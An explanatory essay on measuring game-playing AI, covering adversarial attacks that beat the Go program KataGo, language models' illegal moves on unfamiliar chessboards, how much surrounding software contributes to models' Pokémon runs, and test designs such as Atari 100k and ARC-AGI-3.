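Pong's built-in opponent follows a fixed rule, so a program can safely learn to depend on that rule. Self-play ought to protect better against weaknesses, because a copy of the program that finds one can exploit it, and training should then correct it. An idealised form of self-play provably reaches an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit.

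Real programs that train against copies of themselves can keep making the same errors because the copies share them. Suppose both copies wrongly evaluate a group of stones in Go as safe. The opponent doesn't try to capture the group, so it survives, and the outcome of the game seems to confirm the evaluation. The copies also avoid moves they rate as bad, so they rarely reach positions where those moves would turn out to be good. Millions more games may do little to correct an error if they all avoid the positions that would expose it.

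### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such mistakes in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the attacker, to beat it:

1. The attacker's network started with random values and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because its task was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
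2. When the attacker searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore needed to be able to run KataGo, but the attacker never had access to the numbers inside its network.
3. The attacker first faced an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it moved on to stronger versions and then to versions that searched more.

The first attacker exploited the scoring by getting KataGo to pass when both players passing would end the game with the attacker ahead under the rules used for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness.

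In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group is captured when the opponent occupies every empty point next to it. The new attacker builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but does not defend them, and the attacker captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

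KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it considers before a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Search probably helps so little because the network guides it. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search spends few visits on the moves that capture it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring.

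The attacker is not good at Go. Amateurs beat it easily, although its training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. Choi reports in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

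Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which play far above human level. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs and should win practically no games against programs this strong. People who learned the trick have beaten both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

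### Can training remove the weakness?

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with these rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker won 188 of 400 games with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the KataGo developer's own defence, which by then had been running for much longer. The second alternated between training KataGo against an attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program that used a different kind of network, a vision transformer. KataGo's network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, which might make it hard to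 judge a large ring, while a transformer can relate distant points directly.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
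| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Crowded ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed. In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The other attacks were variations on the ring. A person would find the differences between them subtle, and none is much harder to defend against than the others, but training KataGo against one variation did little to help it against the next.

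The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that the new ring's success rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The long ring won only 4% of games against a search of 4,096 positions. These attackers needed far less computing than it took to train the programs they beat, in one case less than 5% as much.

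The transformer had the same weakness, so KataGo's type of network can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, though they can't rule out a more general problem with neural networks. Training against a varied group of opponents, as AlphaStar did, might help, but they did not test this.

The weakness persisted in KataGo at least until May 2024. The developer has continued to train it since then, so we can't tell from these results how vulnerable the current version is.

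### What an average win rate hides

Suppose a program wins 99% of ordinary games but only 5% of those that reach a certain kind of position. If a share q of its games reach such a position, then

overall win rate = (1 − q) × 99% + q × 5%

If the position arises by chance in one game out of 10,000, the program wins 98.99% of its games, and nobody would notice the problem. An opponent who can bring about the position in 90% of games reduces the win rate to 14.4%. The program is equally skilled in both cases, so an average win rate describes a program only against opponents who don't know which positions to aim for.

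Elo ratings have the same limitation. By the standard formula, an attacker that wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo is rated more than 600 points above it. KataGo is rated far above every amateur, but amateurs beat the attacker. No set of ratings can represent all three results, because ratings work only if a player who beats a strong opponent also beats a weak one.

A match in July 2026 shows how strong KataGo is in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), but he started each game with a two-stone advantage. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the advantage at about 17 points and describes how Shin won the second game by choosing an opening that used up much of the board and then protecting his lead. Shin had five hours, while KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could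 not calculate during his turns.

The best player in the world needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo in normal play, but an amateur who knew how to exploit an earlier version could give it nine stones and still win. Neither result alone is a fair measure of KataGo's skill.

### Language models on unfamiliar chessboards

Language models learn chess mostly from text about it, which covers common openings far more thoroughly than strange positions. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in three sets of 500 positions. The first set came from well-known openings that had each appeared in at least 1,000 games between strong players. For the second, they made ten random moves per side from the normal starting position. For the third, they placed the pieces at random.

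The table gives the share of illegal moves:

| Model | Well-known openings | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT figures are for moves written as a start and end square, and the others are for standard chess notation, so small differences between companies mean little. Claude's last figure is also too high, because the test's length limit cut off 40% of its answers for the random placements. Without those, the share is 54.3%.

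Pleiss and colleagues consider illegal moves their best evidence that the models fail to apply what they know, because the rules are the same in every position. But the rules are harder to follow when a player is in check and may only make moves that end the check. The player to move was in check in 54% of the positions with randomly placed pieces, compared with 0.4% of the openings. In the positions with randomly placed pieces, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves 21.9% of the time when in check but only 0.9% of the time otherwise, so its main difficulty was noticing or answering checks. The weaker models had a broader problem. Even without a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in positions reached by random moves to 51.7% in those with randomly placed pieces.

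The quality of legal moves also declined. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost on average 0.09 pawns per move in the openings, 0.70 after random moves and 1.86 with random placement. Some of this decline probably reflects harder positions, since Leela Chess Zero's average loss also varied between sets, from about 0.04 to 0.54 pawns. But on the random placements, the models without much reasoning did no better than a player choosing legal moves at random. The researchers collected these answers between September 2025 and March 2026, and newer models may do better.

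A network trained only on chess kept to the rules much more reliably. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes this network, which learned to imitate Stockfish on about 525 million positions. The training data excluded every position that can arise only after a pawn has become another piece, such as one with three white queens. The network still made legal moves on 97.2% of boards with extra pieces, and on 90.2% of artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. It could not have memorised these positions, so it must have learned something fairly general about how the pieces move.

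Mészáros and colleagues found that a chess network's strategy carried over to chess variants less well than its ability to make legal moves. They entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of the chess engine Stockfish. It finished third in ordinary chess but fifth in Chess960, which has the same rules apart from a shuffled back row at the start, and its rating relative to the field fell by about 200 points. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it finished last, although about 96% of its moves were legal.

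### Do people have the same weakness?

People also rely on familiar patterns. Much of a chess expert's skill is recognising common arrangements of pieces, which helps little when the pieces are in random places. The chess network's rating against players on Lichess was about the same in ordinary chess (1,550) and Chess960 (1,571), which suggests that shuffling the pieces hurts people about as much as it hurts the network. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that it hurts people because they can no longer use the openings they have memorised, but doesn't hurt Stockfish, which searches for its moves in the same way in both games. Some of the network's opponents on Lichess were other programs, so this is only indirect evidence about people.

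People seem much less likely than the models to forget the rules, though. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices and experts had to detect checks on a board that showed letters instead of the usual symbols. The unfamiliar board slowed them down, but they made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Nobody has tested people on the random placements. The models also received each position as a line of text, which most people would find hard to read too.

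Human experts may also have undiscovered weaknesses as bad as KataGo's, since no attacker has ever been able to play millions of games against a fixed copy of Shin Jin-seo. But amateurs avoid the mistake KataGo makes, so a human expert with a comparable weakness would be losing to a simple plan that beginners could see through.

The clearest difference is how quickly people recover. According to Tseng and colleagues, a person who understands the ring attack can easily tell a novice how to defend against it, and the same advice works for all its variations. KataGo trained on ring positions for well over a year and still lost to new ones. A person can also change plans during or after one bad game, while the KataGo versions in these experiments stayed the same however often they lost.

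KataGo learns a particular defence quickly once it has examples. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. If researchers could find attacks with less computing, they might eventually cover enough variations to make KataGo safe, though a novice would still have needed far fewer examples.

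## When a language model plays a game, what does the surrounding software contribute?

A language model can write "press A" but can't press the button itself, so it needs a harness, the software that feeds it information, stores its notes, offers it tools and carries out its moves. The chess tests by Pleiss and colleagues needed only a simple harness, which turned each position into a line of text and asked for a move. A more elaborate harness can contribute so much that it is hard to tell how much of the score reflects the model's own skill.

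Pokémon is the best-known example. In the main games, a player explores towns and caves, catches creatures and trains them for battle, and must earn eight gym badges to reach the final opponents. Since 2025, people have publicly streamed Claude, Gemini and GPT models playing these games, each with a different harness.

### From the screen to the buttons

A harness can do any of these jobs at each turn:

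- Reading the game: it sends the model a screenshot, and often facts from the game's memory, such as the player's coordinates and the health of each creature.
- Drawing maps: it marks the squares where the player can walk, or builds up a map of the places the player has seen.
- Finding routes: the model names a destination, and the software works out the steps.
- Keeping notes: a model can take in only so much text at once, so the harness regularly replaces the history with a summary and stores notes that the model writes for itself.
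- Listing legal moves: the model picks from a menu, so it can't attempt something the rules forbid.
- Catching errors: it asks again when a reply contains no usable command, or has a second copy of the model criticise the first.

Suppose the player arrives in Cerulean City with an injured team and needs to reach the Pokémon Center, where creatures heal, on the far side of a fence. The table shows whether the model or the harness does each part of the work in three harnesses: one that provides only screenshots, and two from 2025 that *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* compares.

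| Part of the task | Screenshots only | Claude's harness | Gemini's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling which squares are walkable | Model | Software | Software |
| Recognising the right building | Model | Model | Model |
| Remembering places off the screen | Model, in its notes | Model, in its notes | Software, on a text map |
| Planning a way round the fence | Model | Software, if the destination is on the screen | Model, or a second copy of it |

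*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Claude Opus 4.7 mistook the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City for a shop and walked past it, because it had a blue roof, which in later games means a shop. When Claude found the real shop, it worked out its mistake from a screenshot it had stored.

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a second copy of Gemini with its own instructions for finding routes, and another that specialised in puzzles where the player pushes boulders. Gemini did the reasoning in both cases, but a person had decided which problems needed a specialised copy.

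Some harnesses give a model information that a human player would not see. One cave, Rock Tunnel, is dark until a creature lights it up. Claude's harness marked the walkable squares anyway, so Opus 4.7 wasted time on a trip to get the lighting ability.

### The Claude, Gemini and GPT runs

Red and Blue are nearly identical versions of the first Pokémon game, and FireRed is a remake of Red.

| Date | Model and game | Run by | Help specific to the game | Result |
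|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red | Anthropic employee | Game data, walkable squares, route finder | Near the third gym after about 35,000 actions |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | Independent engineer | Game data, map, specialist copies | Finished in 406 hours |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, Red | Community stream | Game data, tile colours | Finished in 6,470 steps |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Red | Anthropic employee | Walkable squares, some labels | Finished |
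| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, FireRed | Anthropic | None | Finished, number of steps unpublished |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, FireRed | Community stream | None | Finished |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, FireRed | Hobbyist | None | First badge in 1,785 turns |

The models can't be ranked by these counts. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the projects have no shared definition of a step, an action or a turn. Opus 4.7, for instance, could queue more button presses in one step than earlier Claude models. It took fewer steps than its predecessor, but one viewer suspected that it needed more presses to make the same progress.

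Joel Zhang, the engineer behind the Gemini stream, adjusted its harness during the first run. According to the stream's FAQ, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he gave no walkthroughs but did tell Gemini to talk to one character twice, because of a bug in the game. Gemini played a second run without such interventions. TechRadar reported in *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* that GPT-5 finished the game in just over a third of the 18,184 steps that OpenAI's earlier model o3 had taken, but two runs on a stream are not a controlled test of the models.

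Claude's slow progress shows how one small piece of help could have changed a result. Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building, largely because it ignored the key it needed, which was lying on the floor. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave, in about 30,000 steps, then stayed there for months because it did not recognise the switches it had to push boulders onto.

The LessWrong post attributes the failure to poor vision. A commenter who watched the run disagrees, because Opus 4.6 often noticed the odd-looking square but dismissed it as decoration. A harness that labelled the switches would have solved the problem in either case, without showing which ability the model lacked.

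Before Opus 4.7's run, the developer added a tool for zooming in and another for storing screenshots. Earlier changes had removed hints about the graphics and a second copy of Claude that criticised the first one's play. Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming, so better vision probably mattered more than the new tools. It also threw away an item that earlier Claude models had used to escape from caves. This was lucky, because escaping reset the puzzles. Nobody has run Opus 4.6 in the new harness, so we don't know how much each cause contributed.

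A newer Gemini model also finished Pokémon Blue, in about March 2026, without most of the aids Gemini 2.5 Pro had in 2025. It had no map, specialist copies or data on walkable squares, but it could still write programs to find routes. Its success doesn't show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could have managed without those aids.

Anthropic says Fable 5 played Pokémon using only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra data about the game. It has not published the harness, the cost or the number of attempts, so the hobbyist Qingze Hu built a similar harness to test the first part of the claim. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), Hu gave Fable 5 a screenshot, its own notes and two tools, one for pressing buttons and one for rewriting the notes. Fable 5 earned the first badge at a cost of $65.40. This supports Anthropic's description of the early game,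 but one badge out of eight doesn't confirm that Fable 5 could finish the game under Hu's conditions.

### The same model with more or less help

Controlled comparisons keep the model or the harness fixed. *Gemini 2.5* reports that changing the model inside Zhang's harness had a strong effect, so the results did not depend on the harness alone. Tests that change the harness are more common.

Language models did very badly in early tests that gave them almost no help from surrounding software. *VideoGameBench* (2025) gave models raw screens from ten games of the 1990s, running in real time. The best model completed 0.48% of the material. It completed 1.6% in a version that paused the game while waiting for the model's response, so slow responses can't have been the main obstacle.

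*lmgame-Bench* (2025) concludes that having models play games without aids is a poor test, because they misread the screen, react to small changes in the instructions and may have seen the games in training. With light aids for perception and memory, the benchmark separated 13 models well. Training a model on one of the benchmark's games also improved its performance on unseen games and on planning tasks outside games.

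An informal experiment, *Research Notes*, added aids one at a time for Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. One tool let a model attach permanent labels to places on the map. It stopped a model from forgetting a Pokémon Center it had already seen, but the overall benefit was marginal.

The PokéAgent Challenge tested how quickly models could reach and win the first gym in Pokémon Emerald. Without a harness, they made practically no progress. Karten and colleagues gave five models the same harness, with a map, a route finder, long-term memory and specialist copies of the model. Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. Average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes.

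Harnesses designed for programming, such as Claude Code, did much worse with the same kinds of models, even though they also had a map and a route finder. The models lost track of what they had already done. Better maps were therefore not enough without a way to maintain a plan over thousands of decisions.

Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, tested whether a model could build this support for itself. The minimal version provided screenshots, buttons and a text map of the visible area. The self-improving version started from the same point, but every so often the model reviewed its recent play and rewrote its instructions, notes and tools. These are the typical results from 24-hour runs of Emerald, measured by 31 milestones:

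| Model | Minimal harness | Self-improving harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Gemini Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 13% or less, for at least about the same cost |

The Flash result comes from a version that started with a harness built in an earlier run, and results for this model varied a lot. The strongest model saved money by building its own tools, but the weakest did worse with the extra software than without it. The effect of a harness therefore depends on the model.

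A hand-built harness with a damage calculator and a list of objectives still needed fewer button presses than the self-improving one. The self-improving harness closed more than half of the gap between the minimal harness and the hand-built one, and fell short mainly inside gyms and in long battles.

Gemini Pro scored 98% with a minimal harness, two months after models without a harness had scored about 0% on the same game. The text map probably explains part of the difference, since models are bad at judging from pixels where they can walk. The models and time limits also differed, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the map helped. Fable 5 finished FireRed without perception aids by June 2026, although Karten and colleagues had called them a prerequisite for any progress that March.

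Memory still makes a large difference to the newest models. Anthropic found that access to stored notes improved Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning and summarising its history raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

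### Games that wait for the model

The main Claude, Gemini and GPT Pokémon streams of 2025 all froze the game while the model thought. This hides how slowly a model plays. Gemini took 406 hours to finish Pokémon Blue, while a person needs about 25 for a game of this kind. Freezing the game distorts Pokémon less than it would StarCraft II, because Pokémon battles wait for the player anyway.

In the PokéAgent Challenge, the game kept running while the agents decided what to do, so slow decisions hurt a team's ranking. The winning team, Heatz, finished in 40 minutes and 13 seconds with 1,608 steps. Another team needed only 649 steps but came fifth because its agent spent longer deciding. Heatz had used a language model to write simple scripts for each stage, then trained a fast neural network to imitate them and improved it with reinforcement learning. The fastest entry that relied on a language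 model throughout took 1 hour and 29 minutes.

FireRed may have waited for Fable 5 to act during the test, although Hu reports that the game ran in real time. In the same account, the session lasted about 6 hours and 45 minutes, but the game's own clock advanced by only about 19 minutes. According to the instructions given to Fable 5, the game moved only when the model acted.

### Walkthroughs in the training data

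Even when a harness provides no maps, a model can draw on what it has already read about the game. At turn 78 of Hu's run, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it would need to collect Oak's Parcel from a shop and deliver it, but the game did not mention the parcel until turn 219. Fable 5 also predicted which creature its rival would choose, and it used the English names of towns although the game was in Chinese.

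Hu told the model in capital letters not to rely on memorised knowledge of Pokémon. The instruction apparently had little effect, and it probably could not have worked fully, because a player needs prior knowledge even to recognise a menu or a health bar.

For comparison, Hu ran the same model and harness on Pokémon Crystal, also in Chinese. Fable 5 started over several times and never got past the first route in 763 turns. Hu concludes that it played FireRed well because it remembered that game in much more detail. This is plausible, but one failed run can't rule out differences in the graphics or bad luck. A later run of Pokémon Sapphire went faster than the FireRed run, and Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports that the model had detailed walkthrough knowledge of Sapphire too. That fits the explanation, although Hu had also changed the instructions.

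Walkthrough knowledge helps more with some parts of a game than with others. Gemini got past Cerulean City in its first run partly because it recalled that the exit was behind a tree the player could cut down. But the LessWrong post finds little sign that models recall how to solve individual puzzles, and Claude lost most of its time on those. Models can do well without a memorised route. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after its training data ended. The model could still have learned useful tactics from guides to the first Slay the Spire.

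### Whose intelligence is in the score?

One view is that a harness written for a single game adds its author's intelligence to the model's score. Whoever gave Gemini a specialist for boulder puzzles had already noticed that these puzzles were a problem and worked out what kind of thinking they need. Hu argues that such a score measures the engineer and the model together. An extreme case is Jev, a decision-making program that is not a language model. Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Jev finished the game in under a week by picking from a list of choices, while Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends. Much of the skill behind that win may have come from the list and the coaching.

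Others reply that people use notes and tools too. Zhang's FAQ defends Gemini's map by arguing that human players build a map in their heads, which language models could not yet do. This is a good argument for letting a model keep a map, but a weaker one for building that map from data in the game's memory. People make mistakes in their mental maps, and making a good one is part of the skill.

The case for crediting the model is much stronger when it builds the tools itself. In Zhang's later runs, Gemini had only general tools for writing programs, taking notes and creating specialist copies of itself. It used them to build route finders and battle planners without being asked, and it wrote out a table of every switch combination to solve one puzzle. A person had provided the general tools but had not told it what the game required. Karten and colleagues automated the same process in their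 self-improving harness.

An aid can reasonably be called general, rather than game-specific, if someone could use it unchanged on a game that the aid's developers had never seen. Notes, summaries, zooming, stored screenshots and the ability to run code all pass this test. Data from the game's memory, marked walkable squares, damage calculators, lists of objectives and instructions for particular puzzles do not. A list of legal moves is general only if the game itself displays it.

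Standard route-finding algorithms work on any map, but they need a map. If the surrounding software extracts it from the game, route finding is a game-specific aid. If the model draws the map from what it sees and writes the route finder itself, both are the model's own work.

A single harness can contain both kinds of aid. Maniar and Banatt switched their game-testing program, Buddy, from one general-purpose harness to another, and Buddy could still complete the whole game. But they kept the same tools in both versions, so the switch doesn't show how Buddy would do without those tools.

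By this standard, Fable 5 finished FireRed with only general aids, if Anthropic's short description is complete. Opus 4.7 had some game-specific help in Red because its harness still marked where it could walk. Gemini 2.5 Pro had much more help in Blue, so its win a year earlier doesn't show that it was the better player.

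## How can a test separate general ability from other advantages?

Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed with only general aids, but it had read a great deal about Pokémon beforehand. Its win could therefore reflect memory as much as an ability to learn unfamiliar games. To tell the two apart, a test has to hold one of them fixed. Researchers have four main ways to do this:

| Method | What it controls | What it misses |
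|---|---|---|
| Equalising the interface | Information, speed and precision | Practice, stored knowledge and calculation |
| Removing one advantage at a time | The advantage removed | Advantages that work together, and any that nobody thought to remove |
| Matching the amount of practice | Time spent on the game | What each player knew before, and how much it calculates |
| Testing on unseen games | Preparation for one particular game | Preparation for that kind of game |

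### Equalising hands and eyes

Canaan and colleagues describe proposed rules for a football match between people and robots. The robots should not run much faster than people and should communicate only through sounds people can hear. These rules are meant to preserve the essence of the game, so that if the robots won, most people would agree they had won at football.

*When Are We Done with Games?* (2019) applies a similar idea to video games. It ignores how each player reaches its decisions and compares only what the player can perceive and how it can act. A critic can then judge a match without seeing the program's code or settling whether search counts as thinking. The paper also compares the game version and match format with those used in human competitions. It concluded that AI had not yet mastered Dota 2 or StarCraft II, because programs had beaten top professionals only in restricted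 versions of the games and in limited formats. OpenAI Five's matches, for example, excluded most of Dota 2's heroes.

This test is designed to leave out practice and stored knowledge, so a program with 200 years of experience would pass if its reactions and view of the game were like a person's.

Even the interface is hard to make equal for programs and people. Madan (2020), in *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans*, points out that AlphaStar was still more precise than a person despite the limits on its actions and camera. It could click on units at the edge of the screen when only a few of their pixels were showing. Madan concludes that even skilled people are not a suitable benchmark for programs in real-time games, but adds that the problem doesn't arise in turn-based games like chess.

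### Why credit depends on the order

Suppose a program wins 50% of its games with neither fast reactions nor good betting. It wins 60% with speed alone, 58% with better bets alone and 75% with both. The contribution of speed to the 25-point improvement depends on when the programmers add it:

- If they add speed first, it brings 10 points, and better bets then bring 15.
- If they add better bets first, those bring 8 points, and speed then brings 17.

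Both calculations are correct, because speed is worth more to a program that bets well. Watson's speed on the buzzer may have made its betting more valuable in the same way, since a player who answers more clues gets more chances to find a Daily Double.

An ablation usually starts with the finished program. Here, removing speed would lower the result by 17 percentage points and removing the better bets would lower it by 15, which adds up to more than the whole improvement. An experiment that started with the bare program would find gains of 10 and 8, which add up to less. The gains don't add up under the standard Elo formula either, since speed alone adds about 70 Elo points and better bets alone add about 56, but the two together add 191.

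The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each advantage's contribution over every order in which the advantages could be added. It gives speed 13.5 points and betting 11.5, which add up to 25. But this is only a reasonable convention for dividing a joint effect, and it would be misleading to say that an experiment found speed to be worth 13.5 points. Publishing all four win rates is more informative. However, ten advantages have 1,024 combinations, and a program like AlphaStar might need separate training for each one.

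### What a fair report would include

Famous matches rarely come with that much information. Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, argue that they reveal little about a program's strengths and weaknesses, because the program usually has many interacting parts, costs too much to test thoroughly and has no comparable rival. They propose that researchers always describe:

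- **The problem:** the task, the measure of success, the information and actions available to the program, and constraints such as a time limit for each decision.
- **The solution:** the hardware, the computing used in training and in play, and any knowledge that people built in.
- **The measurement:** the opponents, the number and variety of trials, and how the researchers combined the results.

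For OpenAI Five, the description would include its direct access to game data and its human-written rules for buying items. Readers could then see which advantages the match didn't control for, but not how much each one mattered.

Volz and Naujoks also suggest a way to isolate an ability such as memory. Researchers would choose several tasks that have only that ability in common and vary how much of it each task requires. They admit this is difficult because players can often solve the same problem in different ways. A player who can't see the enemy's army might remember where it was, choose a plan that works wherever it is, or react quickly when it appears. Researchers couldn't tell from a good score which of these the player had done.

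### Two hours of practice each

AlphaStar and MaNa differed greatly in how much they had practised. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced Atari 100k, the best-known test that limits practice. A program may make only 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games before it is tested. Each decision lasts four frames, so this comes to 400,000 frames per game, or just under two hours of play. Many earlier programs trained on 200 million frames, 500 times as many.

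The standard human scores come from a tester who had practised each game for about two hours, so the program and the tester had roughly equal practice time. In 2021, a program called EfficientZero became the first to score above the human level on average under the two-hour limit. It learned to predict how each game would respond and used its predictions to search ahead. This was a large improvement in learning speed, but the human scores are a beginner's, and the 26 games don't include hard ones such as Montezuma's Revenge.

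A person and a program given equal playing time do not have equal experience, because the person brings a lifetime of it to their first game. In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues found that people learned to play several Atari games well within minutes, while the best programs of the time needed hundreds of hours. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues altered a simple game so that players could no longer rely on some of what they knew about the world, such as what objects are for. The time people needed to finish it rose from about 2 minutes to more than 20.

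Programs have hidden advantages even when they are limited to two hours of play. They can go over the same recorded play thousands of times. Their designers may also test many versions of a learning method on the same 26 games and use the results to choose its settings, so the final program benefits from far more than two hours of experience. A language model may have been trained on a complete guide to the game before it makes its first move.

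Madan thinks researchers should care less about how long a program practised than about how good its decisions are during the test, partly because evolution gave people a head start that is hard to measure. That is reasonable for measuring how well a program plays, but not for measuring how quickly it learns.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet tried to account for both practice and prior knowledge in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

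intelligence = average over many tasks of [skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

The full formula also gives some tasks more weight than others and averages over different courses of training. Prior knowledge, experience and the difficulty of generalising are all based on the length of the shortest computer program that could solve the task. Roughly, prior knowledge is the share of that solution the player had at the start, and experience is the useful information it gained while learning. The difficulty of generalising is the share of the solution that the training examples did not provide.

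Suppose two players reach a skill of 0.8 at a game whose generalisation difficulty is 0.5. The first had prior knowledge of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.1, so its result is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2. The second had prior knowledge of 0.2 and needed experience of 0.6, so its result is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. They play equally well, but the first is four times as intelligent by this measure on this task. A player whose training covered every situation in the test would get 0 however well it played, because it had nothing to generalise.

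This measure accounts for what a win rate leaves out, but nobody can calculate it exactly. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can find the length of the shortest program for a task. Listing everything that a person or a language model knew beforehand is also practically impossible. Someone has to choose the tasks and their weights, and a different choice could change the ranking. The formula also ignores how much computing a player uses.

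### Games nobody has prepared for

Testing players on unfamiliar games is a practical way to avoid some of these problems. In the General Game Playing competition, first held in 2005, programs receive the rules of a game in a formal language shortly before they play, and their programmers can't help them. The General Video Game AI competition does something similar with simple arcade games. In its best-known version, programs receive a list of the objects on the screen and a simulator for trying out moves, and have 40 milliseconds for each decision.

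Both competitions prevent programmers from tuning a program to one game, the way Deep Blue's makers tuned it to chess. But a program that has the rules or a simulator doesn't need to find out how the game works, which is a large part of what people do when they start a new video game. It can rely on fast search instead, as many of the successful entries have.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that Chollet helped design, gives players neither rules nor a simulator. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press at most five keys, undo a move or select a square. Nobody tells them what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and players need to understand only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, move and collide.

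The designers also tried to make the games different from each other. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. There are 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for a competition.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

ARC-AGI-3 scores a player on how many actions it needs to complete each level, compared with people who are also playing for the first time:

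level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A level's score can rise only slightly above 100%, so one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that matches the human standard on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. If it needed twice as many actions on the third level, it would score 25%.

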